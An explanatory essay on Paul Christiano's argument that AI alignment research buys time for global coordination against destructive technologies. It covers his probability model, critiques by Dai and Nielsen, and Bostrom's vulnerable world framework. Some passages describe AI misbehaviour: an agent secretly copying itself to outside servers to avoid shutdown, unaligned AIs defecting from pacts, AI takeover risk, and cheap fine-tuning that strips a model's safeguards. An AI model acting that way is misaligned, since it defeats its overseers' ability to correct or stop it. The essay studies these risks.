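# Paul Christiano's "Handling destructive technology": aligned AI, global coordination and technologies that favor attackers

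## The essay and the problem it addresses

*Handling destructive technology* is a short essay that Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, published on his blog, AI Alignment, on 14 November 2016. The essay is about the value of research that Christiano was himself pursuing, on how to build powerful AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Even if this research succeeded completely, humanity could still destroy itself some decades later with a different invention, unless the world had by then found a way to keep everyone from using it. Christiano grants this in his subtitle, where he writes that solving the AI problem is just "delaying the inevitable" as far as the need for global coordination goes, "but it seems high-impact anyway".

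Christiano was then a doctoral student in the theory group at the University of California, Berkeley. He finished his PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He later ran the Alignment Research Center, and by 2024 he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

In a short description titled *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano calls the blog's contents speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems, and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Much of the blog is about technical schemes, but in this essay he asks whether they would matter even if they worked.

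### What "AI control" meant in 2016

At the time, Christiano called his research "AI control", by which he meant roughly what most people now call alignment. Other researchers have since used the phrase for ways of getting useful work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, by monitoring them and limiting what they can do.

Christiano gave his clearest definition of alignment in April 2018, after he had changed his vocabulary. He called an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants, and compared it to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples in the mistaken belief that the boss prefers them to oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the boss wanted. More knowledge or skill would make the assistant better without making it more aligned.

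For example, a company might ask an AI agent to cut its costs. If the agent cancels the wrong contract because it misread a file, its developers may still have solved the control problem. They have not solved it if the agent secretly copies itself to outside servers so that nobody can switch it off.

"Control" was a slightly wider term than "alignment" is in the 2018 definition. Christiano took it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and it covered any way of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's, including locking the AI in a secure box. Alignment means avoiding the difference in preferences to begin with. Five days after the essay, Christiano published a post on terminology, *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (2016). He then still reserved "alignment" for building AI that shares human values, and he switched to the present usage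 in 2017, after an email discussion with other researchers in the field. The distinction hardly matters for the essay's argument, which depends only on the research aiming at AI that does not turn against the people running it.

### Destructive technology, offense-dominance and the singleton

In the essay's title, "destructive technology" means technology that lets some actor, whether a state, a company, a sect or one person, cause a catastrophe unless others can reliably prevent its use. An example is a method for using equipment that any university laboratory owns to make a virus that spreads like measles and kills most of the people it infects. The method does no harm unless someone somewhere decides to use it and gets the chance.

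Nuclear weapons are a mild case of the problem, because building them takes rare materials and large industrial plants, which other states can watch for. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that a ban is hardest to enforce on technologies that need neither. He also distinguished bans that can tolerate some violations from those that need full compliance. A few factories that break a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do limited harm, but a single release of self-replicating nanobots into the natural environment could be fatal.

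At present, much of people's safety from one another comes from the limits of technology. In 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set out to kill as many people as he could in Norway. He killed 77 and would have killed more if he had had the means. In a later essay, *Surveil things, not people*, Christiano (2018) wrote that this protection would fail if technology advanced until "free use of one person's share of humanity's resources" was enough to destroy the world easily, as it may. Past that point, the peacefulness of almost everybody would no longer keep people safe, because even if only one person in a hundred million wanted to destroy the world, a population of eight billion would include eighty such people.

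Scholars of war and security call a technology offense-dominant when attacking with it is much cheaper or easier than defending against it. The virus is offense-dominant if one person can release it in an afternoon while the defenders need years to develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Encryption usually favors the defender, since a longer key adds little work for the sender but multiplies the work of anyone trying to break it. Offense-dominance does not by itself make a technology catastrophic. Spray paint is offense-dominant, because a wall takes a minute to deface and an hour to clean, but cities can tolerate the damage. The worry is an attack that is cheap, hard to defend against and able to kill everyone. If people could be made immune to the virus within a day of its release, stopping the person who wanted to release it would matter much less. Christiano, however, focuses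 on preventing anyone from using such a technology at all.

That brings in the last of the terms. A singleton is Bostrom's name for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government that could overrule any state and make its rulings stick would be one. The United Nations is not, because it cannot force its most powerful members to do anything, and five of them can veto the decisions of its Security Council. The definition leaves open what sort of agency it is: an elected world parliament would qualify, and so would a global dictator. The attraction of a singleton, for somebody worried about the virus, is that it can forbid the method everywhere and enforce the ban, whereas two hundred sovereign states have to agree to a ban and then each keep to it, and one holdout may be enough to ruin the arrangement. (In replies to readers of the essay, Christiano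 sketched a version that he called a "singleton-lite", a single agency with exclusive access to all technology developed after a certain date.)

### Why an obedient AI leaves the danger in place

AI that does what people want would not by itself solve this problem, because Christiano defines alignment relative to an operator, and anyone can be the operator. The same AI that looks for cures when a hospital runs it would be just as well aligned if it helped a sect that wants to end the human race find a virus to do so. Progress on the control problem makes the AI serve the sect more faithfully.

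A catastrophe could happen even if nobody wanted one. Two rival states might both prefer a world without some new weapon, yet each might build it for fear that the other will, even if the AI systems advising them were perfectly aligned with their governments. Carelessness could also lead to catastrophe. Christiano's definition of an aligned AI allows for mistakes, and one he lists is building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

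One answer is for developers to train their systems to refuse requests for weapons. This is compatible with alignment, so long as the developer counts as the operator and the customer does not. It protects the public from that developer's customers, but it protects the public from everyone else only if every system able to design the virus also refuses, including systems that an army builds for its own use or that a small firm builds without bothering about restrictions. Getting all these developers to adopt and keep the restriction, and checking that they had, would require the coordination that aligned AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

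Aligned AI might also bring the next dangerous technology sooner, because AI that is good at research speeds up invention and some inventions will be destructive. It might equally help governments reach and enforce agreements, and Christiano's answer relies on this.

Control research still seems to have a point, because an AI that nobody controls could wreck a world even if every operator is decent and no one wants a fight. Solving the control problem removes that danger, but it is unclear how much this helps in the end if the same world then has to face the virus.

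### The dilemma

Christiano describes coordination as getting "our house in order", by which he means making arrangements strong enough to stop every actor from using a destructive technology. The case he makes against his own research depends on when, if ever, humanity manages this.

If countries learn to coordinate well enough to prevent the use of destructive technologies before anyone can build dangerous AI, nobody will build it, for the same reason that nobody will release the virus, and research on controlling AI will have made no difference. If they never learn to, that research may get humanity safely past the arrival of AI, but someone will eventually use a later destructive technology and, as Christiano puts it, "we are doomed anyway". Since the research doesn't change the final outcome in either case, someone who accepted this argument would do better to devote their career to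 treaties and institutions.

The dilemma rests on Christiano's explicit assumption that AI is not the last dangerous invention. If it were, solving the control problem would end the danger permanently rather than delay it. In online exchanges about the essay, Christiano said he thought further destructive technologies were likely.

It also assumes that coordination is general, so that an order able to cope with the virus could cope with AI too. One reader of the essay doubted this, writing that a system that reliably stops humans from doing harm might fail against something superhuman, just as a house that is in order for one's family would not stay so if Magneto, the comic-book villain, moved in. Christiano replied that in a house that is totally in order, nobody gets as far as building a powerful unsafe AI. Society would be safe even if such an AI would destroy the world as soon as someone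 switched it on, because the purpose of having one's house in order is to withstand "even the worst technological developments".

The reply succeeds by setting a very high standard. A world that guards its missile silos and virus laboratories perfectly but ignores its data centers does not have its house in order in Christiano's sense. The claim that early coordination would make control research unnecessary is therefore true, but very little in present-day politics suggests that the world will meet this standard before powerful AI arrives.

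The other half of Christiano's claim, that a world that never coordinates is doomed whatever else it does, is plausible because "never" covers a very long time. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each year there is a 1 percent chance that somebody uses a destructive technology with fatal results. The chance of surviving a century is then about 37 percent (0.99^100), and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1 percent. New inventions could also raise the yearly risk. Given enough time, ruin is nearly certain unless the risk shrinks quickly enough for the total to stay bounded, for instance because defenses improve. On these assumptions "doomed" is fair, but the doom may be several generations away. Humanity has survived since 1945 with nuclear weapons under only partial control, even though no singleton has taken charge of them and the number of nuclear states has grown. Any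 further generations that live before the doom arrives would be part of the benefit of control research.

In a roundup of his recent posts, Christiano listed the essay under strategy and described it as an attempt to explain "the upside of AI control" in a universe where humanity must eventually build a singleton anyway. He supposes that the skeptic is right about the need for a singleton and asks what control research is still good for, but he does not argue that a singleton is desirable or even certainly necessary. His answer to the dilemma starts from a future it leaves out, in which the world fails to coordinate before AI arrives, survives its arrival because somebody has solved the control problem, and then manages to coordinate before the next destructive technology appears.

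## Why alignment could matter even if coordination is needed anyway

The argument from that future has four steps.

1. Dangerous AI may well arrive before the world has its house in order, and before any other technology that would destroy an uncoordinated world.
2. If researchers have solved the control problem by then, humanity survives the arrival of AI and gains some time before the next destructive technology.
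3. AI that does what people want can help them coordinate as well as help them build weapons.
4. So there is a substantial chance that the world coordinates in the time gained.

So Christiano can accept that control research only buys time and still think it very valuable. Dialysis doesn't cure kidney failure either, but it keeps many patients alive until they can get a transplant.

The argument depends heavily on the third step. States often fail to agree on arms limits because they cannot check one another's compliance, and AI could make checking easier, for instance by analyzing inspection data that human staff could not read in time. In a reply to one reader, Christiano went further and doubted that even a singleton-lite could be stable without significant progress on control. An agency that used AI systems to police the world would need to be able to trust them.

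### The model

Soon after the essay, Christiano turned the argument into what he called a "very crude quantitative model" in a forum discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. P1 is the probability that the world coordinates before anyone develops AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to the control problem. P2 is the probability that it coordinates before the next destructive technology after such AI.

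Suppose that AI is the last danger. If the world has already coordinated, which has probability P1, control research changes nothing. If it hasn't, control research determines whether humanity loses everything. Solving the control problem is then worth 1 − P1, where 1 is the value of everything humanity could achieve if things go well.

If other destructive technologies follow, a world without a solution comes through only if it coordinates before AI, which has probability P1. A world with a solution has until the next technology, so its chance is P2, and the solution is worth P2 − P1. Christiano claimed that

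P2 − P1 ≥ 0.5 × (1 − P1),

so that later dangers at most halve the value of solving the control problem.

The claim has a simpler equivalent. Let q be the probability that a world which failed to coordinate before AI manages it afterwards, in time for the next technology. There are two ways to have coordinated by the later date, before AI or in the gap, so

P2 = P1 + (1 − P1) × q, and therefore P2 − P1 = (1 − P1) × q.

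Accounting for later dangers multiplies the value of control research by q. Christiano's inequality holds exactly when q is at least 1/2, and he said that his claim comes down to this condition. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Illustration | P1 | P2 | Value if AI is the last danger | Value if others follow | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world has even odds after AI | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
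| The world rarely recovers after AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| The world probably coordinates early | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first row only just meets Christiano's condition. In the second, the later dangers remove seven eighths of the value of control research. The third row also meets the condition, but control research is worth little there because the world probably won't need it. The bound of one half therefore limits how much someone who believes in later dangers should discount control research, but it doesn't show that the research was valuable to begin with, which requires P1 to be low.

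The bound also doesn't show that control research is a better use of money or talent than coordination work. Christiano conceded this in the same discussion. He suspected control research was more effective but could imagine being wrong, and said the question mattered little to his own choice because he was better suited to technical work.

A small extension of the model shows why the comparison is hard. If researchers solve the control problem in time with probability s, the world's overall chance is P1 + (1 − P1) × s × q. With P1 at 0.2 and both s and q at 0.5, the total is 40 percent. Raising either s or q by 10 percentage points adds 4 points to the total. Raising P1 by 10 points adds 7.5, because a world that coordinates early doesn't need the other two things to go right. But P1 may be by far the hardest of the three to raise.

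### When several dangers follow

In Christiano's model, the world must coordinate before the next destructive technology after AI arrives, so it makes no difference how many others would have come later. This is too pessimistic if some of these technologies have specific remedies, as AI has in control research. For the virus, the remedy might be a vaccine that laboratories can make in days. In the second row of the table, the world has a one-in-eight chance of coordinating in each gap between dangers. If it also has an even chance of finding a specific remedy each time it fails to coordinate, its chance of coordinating eventually rises from 12.5 to about 22 percent, because it sometimes survives to try again. If it finds the remedy nine times in ten, the chance rises to about 59 percent, and Christiano's condition then holds.

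If coordination isn't general, a series of destructive technologies instead lowers the value of solving the control problem. Suppose every new technology needs its own treaty, and the world has a 50 percent chance of securing each one. The chance of getting past five technologies is then about 3 percent (0.5^5), and the value of solving the control problem falls from 0.8 to 0.025. Christiano's definition of a house in order excludes this case, but the history of arms control looks more like it. States negotiated separate treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and success with one did not automatically carry over to the next.

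### Whether AI has to come first

The order of events also matters. If the virus arrives before dangerous AI and the world is not ready, everyone dies before control research can help. AI could cause this while still under human control, since a system too weak to take over a country might still be able to help a small group design a pathogen. If the chance that dangerous AI comes first is f, the value of control research must also be multiplied by f.

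Surviving AI also requires developers to implement an alignment solution once one is known. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that the advantage of moving first pushes developers to deploy quickly, so they might not implement even a known solution properly, and a company that slows down for safety may lose ground to less careful competitors. In Christiano's model, "solving AI control" has to mean that everyone able to build dangerous AI uses the solution. Getting them to use it already takes some coordination, though much less than a singleton would.

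### Keeping order among superhuman agents

Christiano answers the Magneto objection by saying that an orderly world never builds a powerful unsafe AI. This answer applies to coordination before AI. It also requires so much early coordination that P1 becomes small, which helps the case for control research.

It doesn't address coordination after AI, when the order has to cope with superhuman systems that already exist. If all of those systems are aligned, the threat comes from people with superhuman help, but whoever enforces the rules has that help too. That may be enough, but an attacker has to succeed only once. Dai made this point in the forum discussion about a different case, an AI guarding a group of people over a long period. The objection is still a reason to set q lower than one would for a world of unaided humans.

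### Where the one half comes from

Dai thought that a q of 1/2 "seems really high". He read Christiano as arguing only that AI could help with coordination as much as with destructive technology, and he did not see how that justified even odds.

A simple calculation supports Christiano's argument. If, in any given year after AI arrives, the world has a 1 percent chance of coordinating and a 3 percent chance of meeting the next destructive technology, coordination comes first about one time in four (1 ÷ (1 + 3)). If AI makes both ten times as fast, one of them will happen sooner, but their ratio is still 1 to 3, so coordination is no more likely to come first. For coordination to have an even chance of coming first, AI would have to speed it up three times as much as it speeds up destructive technology.

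So Christiano must also assume that either the world was already as close to coordinating as to the next danger, or AI favors coordination. There is some reason to believe the second, since most people don't want the virus to exist, and most of the world's AI would therefore be working for people who want it stopped. But a treaty requires agreement among many parties, each with its own elections and suspicions, and AI can't speed up a legislature the way it can speed up a chemist's work.

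### Philosophical hurdles

The exchange with Dai had begun with a different kind of danger. Dai expected that AI systems would have to solve philosophical problems correctly under time pressure, such as how to improve themselves without losing their values, or on what terms to merge with other AIs.

Christiano illustrated the merging problem with two AIs of equal influence, which could jointly create a powerful agent to secure control over the future and later flip a coin for that control. Dai replied that this would suit an AI that values each extra unit of resources equally, since it values half of everything for certain as much as an even chance of everything, but would be a terrible deal for an AI that values each extra unit much less than the last. Even having the coin flip as the fallback would weaken the second AI's bargaining position. Christiano thought that simple mechanisms would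 capture most of the gains anyway, and that any remaining problem was separate from AI control.

Christiano also argued that philosophical hurdles fit his existing model. A philosophical mistake that ruins the future resembles a destructive technology because a well-coordinated world could stop anyone from acting on a poorly considered answer. He and Dai both expected destructive technologies anyway, so adding philosophical hurdles would only change the date of the next deadline and should lower the value of control research by much less than half.

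Dai saw a crucial difference between destructive technology and philosophical difficulties. Nearly every AI, aligned or not, has reason to prevent a technology that would destroy it along with everyone else, but only aligned AIs have to wait while slow humans make up their minds about philosophical questions. Unaligned AIs would have no reason to join a pact to wait, and would use the delay to get ahead. Another participant answered that unaligned AIs might not have simple goals either, and could need just as long to work out what they want.

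Dai's point is good if powerful unaligned AIs still exist after researchers solve the control problem. They would if some developers didn't adopt the solution, but then the world wouldn't really have cleared the first hurdle. If everyone adopted it, the remaining trouble would come from impatient people. They might also refuse to wait, but unlike unaligned AIs, they share the risk of getting the answer wrong.

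### Nielsen's case that alignment work backfires

The model assumes that control research does not affect P1 or q. The physicist Michael Nielsen disagrees in his 2025 essay *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at almost everything. Nielsen does not deny that such systems could go rogue, but he argues that the deeper danger is the power they confer, whoever wields it, because a deep understanding of nature leads to both cures and weapons. He asks what Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin and tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s, could have done with a superhuman scientific adviser.

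Alignment protects against this only while the safeguards stay in place, and Nielsen thinks they won't. Militaries and open-source groups will want systems without them, and removing them is cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Alignment also makes AI more useful and easier to sell, which speeds up the whole industry while society's other protections fall behind. For example, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, which OpenAI then used to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

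In the model's terms, Nielsen argues that alignment research lowers P1 by bringing dangerous AI forward, and lowers q by putting more dangerous knowledge within reach before institutions are ready for it. Suppose P1 would be 0.2 without the research, and the research cuts P1 to 0.1 and q from 0.5 to 0.25. If the research succeeds, the world's chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 33 percent, compared with 20 percent without it. That gain is much smaller than the 40 points in the first row of the table. But if the world had even odds of coordinating before AI, and the research cut them to 0.3 and left q at 0.2, then even technically successful research would leave the world worse off, lowering its chance from 50 percent to 44 percent.

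Nielsen's conclusion therefore holds only if the world has a fair chance of coordinating before AI and alignment research removes much of that chance. Readers who replied to his essay disputed the first condition. One described a race between American and Chinese companies in which nobody with power worried about making AI too smart, and called alignment research the only organized effort to make the outcome good. If P1 is close to zero, alignment research can't reduce it by much. Another reader suggested aligning AI to a principle of not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with, which would raise q if every developer adopted it.

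Alignment work can also have the opposite effect on P1. Christiano told another participant in the forum discussion that convincing evidence that control is hard would help get AI researchers to coordinate. Nielsen's criticism seems right about alignment work that mainly improves products, but it has less force against work that shows why some way of building AI is unsafe.

### Christiano's position in 2026

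Ten years after the essay, Christiano thinks the first hurdle may be very near. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. His main worry is that companies will automate AI research, after which each generation of AI would help to build the next. He wrote that the first six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected full automation to be several months to several years away.

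Two months later, Christiano sounded even more worried. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Other researchers differ widely on the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI research will become self-reinforcing and produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

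Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano first wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down because its models were going wrong, an adversary that had stolen its methods could race ahead. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. In the board statement, he had also written that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

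Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, remarked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that apart from the timing, this is close to the picture Christiano might have drawn in 2016. The timing matters because in the essay's argument, the world first handles AI by technical means and then uses the time gained to coordinate. In 2026 Christiano asks for some coordination beforehand, so that there is time to solve the technical problem at all. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving.

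A pause among a few companies would hardly affect P1, because it falls far short of the global coordination that P1 refers to. It would instead affect s, the chance that researchers solve the control problem in time. With P1 at 0.05 and q at 0.5, a pause that doubled s from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the world's overall chance from about 19 to 34 percent. Limited coordination before AI and technical research would then complement each other, whereas the dilemma presented them as competing options.

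A rapid takeoff could also lower q. The board statement discusses only AI, but AI that compresses a decade of algorithmic progress into months might speed up other sciences in a similar way, at least where experiments are quick. The next destructive technology could then follow within a few years, perhaps less time than governments would need to negotiate an agreement and build the means to enforce it. They would have longer if Erdil is right, since his median date for full automation is 2040.

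## What coordination would have to control

The time needed to reach such an agreement depends partly on how much it has to cover. Guarding a few hundred factories is less work than monitoring eight billion people, and more governments might agree to it. Christiano's "singleton-lite" is coordination of this narrower kind.

### The singleton-lite

The idea came up on the forum LessWrong, where a reader of the essay thought that nobody could enforce such an order without AI "doing incredibly intrusive work all over the place". Christiano replied that this would only strengthen his case, since coordination would then depend on AI, but he also disagreed with it. He asked the reader to imagine a world like ours in which one agency has exclusive access to all technology developed since 1950, much as a modern state has a monopoly on violence. The agency prevents dangerous AI by controlling each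 stage of the supply chain:

1. Nobody else can run a powerful AI, because the agency controls all the powerful computers.
2. Nobody else can build powerful computers, because it controls all the factories that make chips.
3. Nobody else can build a chip factory, because it controls the advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis that such a factory depends on.

The agency would have to defend these sites and stop criminals from secretly building a rival industry. Christiano doubted that this would take especially invasive surveillance. A secret chip industry would need hundreds of people working together, and police forces already track criminal groups of that size. The police could ignore a lone fanatic, because one person could not make advanced chips in a garage. Even rich states have found making such chips hard. One Dutch company, ASML, has for years been the only seller of the machines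 that print the most advanced ones.

A government could instead let everyone have the technology and watch them closely enough to prevent misuse. Christiano thought this was feasible too, since cheap human-level AI could monitor everyone and much simpler systems could probably do most of the monitoring. But he thought people would be much better off with no access to powerful computers than with access under that degree of surveillance. A practical reason to prefer guarding the factories is that it leaves more time to catch violations. If the guards overlook a secret chip plant at first, they have years to find it before it produces anything, whereas someone who already owns a dangerous machine may need only an afternoon to do harm.

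Some readers were horrified, and one said he would prefer destruction by AI to such a world. Christiano answered that he had said "we can imagine X", not that anyone should try to create it. He also meant the date of 1950 as an analogy. An agency formed in 1935 could have controlled post-1950 technology without confiscating anything, and he was thinking of one that would form gradually and control technology developed after, say, 2040.

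The analogy fits AI less well in 2026, because the powerful computers already exist and private companies own or rent them. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. An agency that started now would have to seize these computers or impose conditions on the companies that run them.

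### Surveilling things

Christiano returned to the subject in his 2018 essay *Surveil things, not people*, which starts from the premise that one person's share of the world's resources may someday be enough to destroy the world. He proposes monitoring powerful equipment rather than people, and divides technology into light and heavy. Light technology is roughly what an individual or small group could easily obtain when he wrote the essay, and anyone may use it unobserved. Heavy technology is everything else. People may own it, but it must stay under surveillance in places where no individual or small group can use it on their own.

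This requires less than the singleton-lite. The owner of an automated laboratory could still make medicines in it and would lose only the right to work there unwatched. The remedy also fits the premise, because people in a richer future are more dangerous as a result of their machines. Without those machines, a would-be killer is about as dangerous as one today. But the remedy works only if the line between light and heavy technologies is drawn in the right place. If some combination of light technologies can kill everyone, someone could try it without being watched.

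### Bostrom's vulnerable world

That possibility is central to the framework that Bostrom set out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

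- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is less severe than the ruin Christiano has in mind. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

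| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Each of two nuclear powers can win by striking first | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little damage, which adds up to a disaster | Global warming is several times worse than in reality | Global governance, to make every state enforce limits |
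| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intends to run | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More caution before the first use |

A singleton-lite would deal with Type 2a, because a single agency has no rival to race or fear. Bostrom cites the competition to build superintelligent AI as a possible real case of Type 2a, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Type 0 is a problem even for a well-coordinated world, which would go ahead because it mistakenly believed that the benefits were larger than the risk. American scientists made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

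For Type 1, the singleton-lite works only if the weapon requires something scarce. To stop people from building the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, the agency would have to confiscate every window pane. Bostrom's remedy for such cases is mass surveillance. In his High-tech Panopticon scenario, everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Some states might refuse to police their citizens this way, so global governance would also be necessary.

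Christiano and Bostrom are closer on practical measures. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This approach monitors things rather than people. It would be enough only if every cheap route to catastrophe required some object rare enough to guard, and nobody can know that about technologies that don't exist yet.

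Waiting for a dangerous discovery before preparing controls is risky. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining a few days later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system takes years to build. An agency that guards factories would also have to prepare, because it must control the equipment before the discovery makes it dangerous.

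### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had yet to see a data series that showed this for guns, poison, germs or hacking, though many people in the technology world said at the time that it was happening. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Nuclear weapons are vastly more lethal than rifles, but the two are about equally lethal per dollar, and the larger weapons need big teams.

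This is a good reason not to treat the danger as already here. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Christiano and Bostrom worry about crossing a threshold, and the record could look flat until then.

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates people who would use mass destruction for some further purpose from people who want it for its own sake. Governments can negotiate with the first group. The second group is far smaller, according to the post, and its members are therefore probably less competent and well connected. But when a single attacker is enough, reducing the number of potential attackers helps only a little. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. An attacker's competence also matters less if they can ask an AI for help.

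### Who controls the agency

One LessWrong participant asked Christiano how people could remove the agency from power, and what would counterbalance it once it alone had advanced technology. Christiano answered neither question, though he had already said that the agency need not be any more of a dictatorship than other governments are, and he pointed out elsewhere in the thread that democracies also pass and enforce laws. The questions are serious because a democratic government that refuses to leave office has to worry about its own army, taxpayers and neighbors, while the agency would have much less to fear from any of them. Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently.

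Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might preempt a worse one built in panic after a disaster. That is plausible, but a panicking government could also take over the careful system. He would therefore divide control among several independent parties, all of whom must consent before the system can operate. This helps as long as they stay independent.

Better technology could at least limit what the watchers learn. In his 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Ben Garfinkel compares a police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb with one who uses a sniffer dog, which reveals only whether the bag contains a bomb. Cryptography can similarly limit what a search of data reveals. To find someone who robbed three banks, police have traditionally collected the records of every phone near each bank, but they can now compute which numbers appear in all three sets without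 seeing the rest. Garfinkel also says similar methods could let inspectors verify an arms agreement without learning military secrets. These methods answer much of the privacy objection but do little to limit the agency's power, which comes from controlling the machines.

Other readers feared that the agency would freeze technology and hold back medicine. Another participant, who defended the idea, assumed that regulated companies and research laboratories could still use powerful computers if they made clear that they were not building AI, just as regulated power plants supply nuclear energy to civilians. This arrangement was easier to imagine in 2016. Laboratories now use AI to design medicines, and similar systems could help design pathogens, so an inspector would have to examine what a computer is doing as well as who owns it.

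### The nuclear comparison

Christiano asked his critics how the singleton-lite differed from state control of nuclear weapons in its effect on liberty. One critic in the thread pointed to North Korea, which left the Nonproliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Christiano accepted that control had stopped most actors but not all.

Nuclear control has worked much better against individuals than against states. Bostrom counts nine nuclear states, but no terrorist group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states can produce but terrorist groups cannot. This supports Christiano's claim that guarding a scarce input removes the need to watch everybody.

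North Korea succeeded in building nuclear weapons because no higher authority could enter its territory and shut the plants down. A singleton-lite would have that authority by definition, so the case is better evidence of how hard one would be to establish than of whether it would work. The Cold War also suggests that establishing one would be hard. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but the world's arsenals still grew to about 70,000 warheads, and decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament.

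In one way, the comparison also makes the singleton-lite look more workable than it is, because a single defiant state like North Korea might be enough to defeat a ban on the virus, while the nuclear regime could survive a tenth nuclear state.

### Whether dangerous AI needs scarce hardware

Another LessWrong reader thought the nuclear analogy did not hold for AI, because anyone with programming tools might be able to create a powerful system. If so, AI would belong to Bostrom's Type 1 rather than Type 2a, and controlling chip factories would no longer be enough.

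Evidence from 2026 partly supports this reader. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took under 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above that number, so the requirement would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

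In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal would leave algorithms public on the grounds that governments could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If the size needed keeps falling, clusters that nobody monitors will become dangerous. Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most", so Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

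Performing 10^26 operations would still take about 8,000 H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, a full year, since each performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A terrorist cell could not buy and hide that many chips, though plenty of large companies could afford them. But if better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year (an invented rate), then after four years about 100 chips could reach that level in a year.

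Kaplan's figure covers the training of finished models and not the experiments that produced the better algorithms. He calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

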